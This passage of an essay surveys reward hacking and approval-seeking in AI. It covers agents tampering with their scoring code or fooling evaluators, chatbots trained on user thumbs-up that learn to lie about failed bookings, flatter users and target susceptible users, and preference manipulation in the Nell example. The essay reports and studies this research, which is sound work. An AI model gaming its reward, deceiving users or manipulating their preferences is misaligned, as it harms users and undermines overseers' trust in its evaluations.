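*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar problem in longer training. The reward depended on an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy improved at first. Much later, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator would approve. Supplying correct answers for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

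*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested rewards that depend on a model's own confidence or on agreement among its answers. All of them eventually failed, no matter how the researchers adjusted the training. Some led to very short answers and others to repetitive padding. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model can learn to insert praise of its own work to raise its score from a judge. The developers responded by basing part of the reward on fixed rules that praise couldn't influence.

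Tests of AI agents on programming work give very different figures for how often they tamper. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gave agents machine learning tasks in a workspace where they could edit the code that calculated their score. The agents tried to tamper with this code in about half of attempts. Locking the code stopped this completely but typically made runs 25% to 31% longer.

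*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in similar tasks, and agents took them in 57% of runs, ranging from 21% for a Kimi model to 76% for a Claude Opus model. Many of these cases are better described as reward hacking, which Africa and Ting define as exploiting a reward that measures the wrong thing. Wireheading is the special case where the agent interferes with the measurement itself. The boundary isn't always clear. Africa and Ting describe a robot hand that learned to hover between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. They count this as reward hacking, but the hand was also blocking the evaluator's view.

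By contrast, *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, found attempts to exploit the task or its grader in 38 of 2,912 runs by fourteen models, or 1.3%. The lower rate doesn't show that newer agents are more honest, because *BAITBENCH* deliberately included opportunities to cheat, while the *OWE-Bench* grader kept its own clean copy of the code and no attempt to tamper with grading raised a score. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this kind of isolation to work indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. They would rather build agents that gain nothing by tampering.

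## AI systems that make people content

An AI rewarded for pleasing people can get a perfect score by changing the people, even if it leaves its own sensors alone. Bill Hibbard's first proposal for safe AI had this flaw, as he admitted eleven years later. In a 2001 article quoted in the essay *Magical Categories*, he suggested building machines whose basic emotion would be "unconditional love for all humans". Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that ability into far more intelligent machines, which would get positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy.

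### From smiling faces to altered people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because it assumes an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that a machine can distinguish two things and still put them in the same category. Suppose it learns from three photos of smiles, which count as happiness, and eight photos of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, which don't. A rule that counts molecular smileys as smiles fits those eleven photos as well as a rule that excludes them. People do something similar when they say the Mona Lisa is smiling, though they know it is a painting.

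Hibbard was probably right that recognition would improve. Today's language models can easily explain why a drawing of a smile isn't a happy person. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he argued that people learn what their close companions value, and that machines much more intelligent than humans should be able to do the same. But a recognizer that works on ordinary examples may still fail on the strange ones that a powerful optimizer would look for.

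Better recognition also doesn't answer Yudkowsky's other objection. Suppose the machine identifies human smiles perfectly. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies of them.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making us smile. It paralyses our facial muscles into constant smiles. If its programmers change the goal to making us happy, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. Bostrom adds that the AI may understand that the programmers meant something else, but it implants the electrodes anyway because its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers intended.

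Hibbard had told critics that he didn't mean drug-induced ecstasy, and by 2008 he had made the goal "long-term life satisfaction", which is close to what Veenhoven and Layard want governments to pursue. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that this doesn't work either, because the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, as Huxley's hatchery does. This problem is more serious than the smiley faces because it could arise even if the machine measured satisfaction flawlessly and people were as satisfied as they seemed.

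A hedonist might not object to engineered satisfaction, as long as it brought pleasure. Yudkowsky objects to it in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), where he recalls hearing the futurist Greg Stock predict that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him he wouldn't take them. When Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that real research couldn't compete, Yudkowsky said that in that case he would make sure never to take them.

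Yudkowsky points out that happiness can be one reason for a choice without being the only one. Someone who claims that all value comes down to happiness has to show that nothing else counts, not just that happiness is usually involved or matters most. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if somebody really makes it and somebody enjoys it. He wouldn't value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures nobody ever saw. He also cares whether people reach a good state by their own efforts, even if they would never find out that someone else had arranged it.

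Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill is no better evidence about what is good for people than anyone's refusal of the experience machine. But an engineer has to ask what people want from a powerful machine, which is different from the philosopher's question of what is good for them. If most people want more than happiness, a machine that maximizes happiness won't do what they want, even if hedonism is true.

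### Which desires should count

Giving people what they want is harder when an AI system can change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It isn't obvious which instruction the assistant should follow. If its training rewarded her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then really be satisfied, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

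Most methods for training AI on human preferences assume that a person has one fixed reward function, *R*, which scores everything the system does. Carroll and colleagues replace it with *R*θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The system's actions can change θ, so the same person may give an action a high score in one state of mind and a low score in another. The designer then has to choose between the two scores.

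Suppose a system looks after Nell, who loves books, for ten weeks. Each week it can either leave her to read or condition her to love golf and hate books. The conditioning takes effect at the end of the week and wears off after a week without treatment. Nell's ratings depend on her state of mind at the time.

| | A week of reading | A week of conditioning and golf |
|---|---|---|
| Nell when she loves books | 5 | −10 |
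| Nell when she loves golf | −10 | 10 |

If each week counts as Nell rates it at the time, ten weeks of reading are worth 50. Ten weeks of conditioning are worth −10 for the first week and 10 for each of the other nine, which makes 80, so the system conditions her. Over *n* weeks, conditioning wins if

−10 + 10(*n* − 1) > 5*n*, or *n* > 4.

A system that plans three weeks ahead will therefore leave her alone, and one that plans five weeks ahead will not.

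Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which ratings count. Applied to Nell, they work out as follows.

| Which ratings count | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her rating at each moment | Conditions her | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Her rating at the end | Conditions her, even if it has only one week | Her earlier wishes count for nothing |
| Her rating at the start | Leaves her to read | She can't change her mind |
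| The ratings she would have given without the system | Leaves her to read | The system can't help her improve on her natural development |
| Her rating at each moment, with a ban on altering how her desires develop | Leaves her to read | There may be little the system can usefully do |
| Her rating of the present week only | Leaves her to read | The system can't plan, and quick tricks still pay |
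| The ratings of whichever Nell the designers think is right | Depends on the designers | Somebody has to choose |
| Only improvements that every possible Nell prefers to inaction | Leaves her to read | Almost nothing may qualify |

Counting the ratings people give at the end is roughly Skinner's standard, that a designed world should please those who will live in it. Carroll and colleagues think much of chatbot training today resembles this rule, because people judge a reply after it has had a chance to influence them. Recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, are closer to counting ratings at each moment, because they learn from clicks as they happen.

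Following Nell's original wishes seems to protect her from conditioning, but if somebody had conditioned her before the system arrived, the same rule would keep her playing golf for life. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that follows his original wish will push him into poetry and keep encouraging him even when he hates it.

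The rules that refer to what would happen without the system make sense for an adult like Nell, but they help much less with the World State's infants. Any upbringing shapes what a baby comes to want, and without the hatchery most of those babies wouldn't exist, so there is no unconditioned version of a Delta whose wishes the nurses could have consulted.

Planning only a short way ahead isn't reliably safe either. A system that does this will use clickbait, because people click on it now and are disappointed only later. A system that plans further ahead may avoid it, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning.

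Carroll and colleagues also notice that you can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is good. Suppose Nell is an alcoholic, reading stands for drinking, and golf stands for sobriety. She rates her first week of treatment at −10 and is glad of every week after that. The arithmetic is the same, but most people would now want the system to go ahead. To explain the difference, they would have to mention something the ratings leave out, such as her health or whether the change leaves her more able to reconsider how she lives.

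None of the eight rules works well everywhere. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of how to do it. That is some reassurance about an assistant roughly as capable as a friend, but less about a machine that could change someone's tastes as thoroughly as the hatchery does.

### Training chatbots on approval

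Companies train chatbots partly on which replies people approve of. Traditionally, paid workers supplied most of these ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the ratings come from users instead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model that had already undergone safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down.

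Within a few rounds, the chatbot was behaving badly in all four settings tested. It encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a flight booking failed, it told the customer that the booking had gone through, or asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. When users asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, it left out the drawbacks. It also agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

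The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and behaved properly with the rest. It scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training.

Adding safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and started talking people out of their trips instead. When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, much as Mond defends soma. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer.

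The experiment shows that a small minority of exploitable users could be enough to teach a chatbot these habits. It can't show how often real users would do so, because Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to be exploitable.

In a milder case involving real users, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

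OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't say how much each change had contributed, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

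Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. Measuring how much people like a chatbot is a poor way to detect flattery, because people generally enjoy being flattered.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often AI models side with users. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models said the writer wasn't at fault 51% of the time on average.

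The researchers then ran two randomized experiments. In the first, 804 people read about somebody else's quarrel and a reply from an AI. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to take their side or not. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. In the first experiment, the differences in feeling in the right and in willingness to repair the relationship were larger, at 62% and 28%.

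These effects are sizeable for one conversation, but the experiments measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. Being willing to use a chatbot again is also much weaker than depending on one. And since nobody had independently judged the quarrels in the live experiment, some of the people who became more convinced they were right may have been correct.

### Disempowering conversations that users like

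Data from real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. This definition largely overlaps with Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed and autonomous.

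A transcript rarely shows what someone actually values, so the researchers looked for conversations that could have these effects. Another Claude model rated each conversation from none to severe, and in a check, its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the following rates for severe cases.

| Risk | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
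|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms that government agents are following the user | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves decisions in many parts of life to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each risk. About 40% of the conversations were about software, where problems were rare. The highest rates were in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

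The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the advice in ways that didn't match their values. Some of them had sent a lover or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief kept giving unusually high ratings, even though some had lost money or ended relationships because of it.

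People who rate their conversations aren't typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging reply. But the contrast between the two groups is what one would expect if ratings correct only the mistakes that users notice. A man who regrets sending a text message can give the conversation a thumbs-down, but a man who has wrongly come to believe that his neighbours are spying on him has no reason to, because he thinks the chatbot helped him find out the truth.

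This doesn't mean that Anthropic's training rewards such replies. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and can supply the reward in training. On 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, choosing the replies it scored highest didn't much change the share of disempowering ones.

In most of these conversations, people asked Claude what to do or whether they were wrong, and usually accepted the answer. Claude wasn't pushing them towards anything. They are therefore better compared to an adult in the World State who takes soma after a bad evening than to a child there, whose conditioning starts before the child can ask for anything. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the adult was taught for years while asleep to favour soma, and Claude users have had no such teaching about Claude.

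### AI companions and soma

People who talk to an AI for company are looking for comfort, so this use resembles soma even more closely. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI hasn't replaced human friends for most of them.

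Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but this is only a correlation. Lonely people may turn to AI, AI may make people lonelier, or something else may cause both. In the same survey, young people who scrolled through short videos and posts when lonely found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. Yet those with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, so how much something seems to help at the time may be a poor guide to how lonely a person is in general.

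Randomized trials can better separate cause from effect. In experiments by the business researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues, a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier at the end, but participants largely chose how much to use it, so this too is a correlation.

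Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Loneliness fell slightly more in the fourteen-day group (estimated effect −0.10, *p* = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they went back to AI. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person, partly because they asked people for help with things they would normally have given to ChatGPT.

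But 84% of the participants used AI mainly for work, so the trial provides little evidence about AI companions. Participants also knew whether they were giving up AI for a day or two weeks, and some may have expected the longer break to benefit them. If the result is correct, it suggests that an AI tool can make people slightly lonelier even when it isn't designed to be a companion.

Mond's government hands out soma to keep order and teaches children to want it, whereas companies offer chatbots to win customers. Nobody has to use a chatbot, and a dissatisfied user can complain, leave, or try a rival company's. But the companies care about their customers' happiness mainly as a way of keeping them, and one that depends on return visits could even profit from a user who stays lonely. Return visits are evidence that users want the chatbot, but as the rats and patients with electrodes showed,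 people can want things they don't much enjoy.

In both, reported satisfaction counts as success. A hedonist can fairly object that a thumbs-up is a crude measure of happiness, and that a machine that maximized happiness would take into account the quarrel the user never made up. A company could improve the measure by asking people a month later whether a conversation had been good for them, which would catch the regretted text messages. But this would still be a form of Carroll and colleagues' rule that counts only the final rating, and a system whose influence never wore off would score best.
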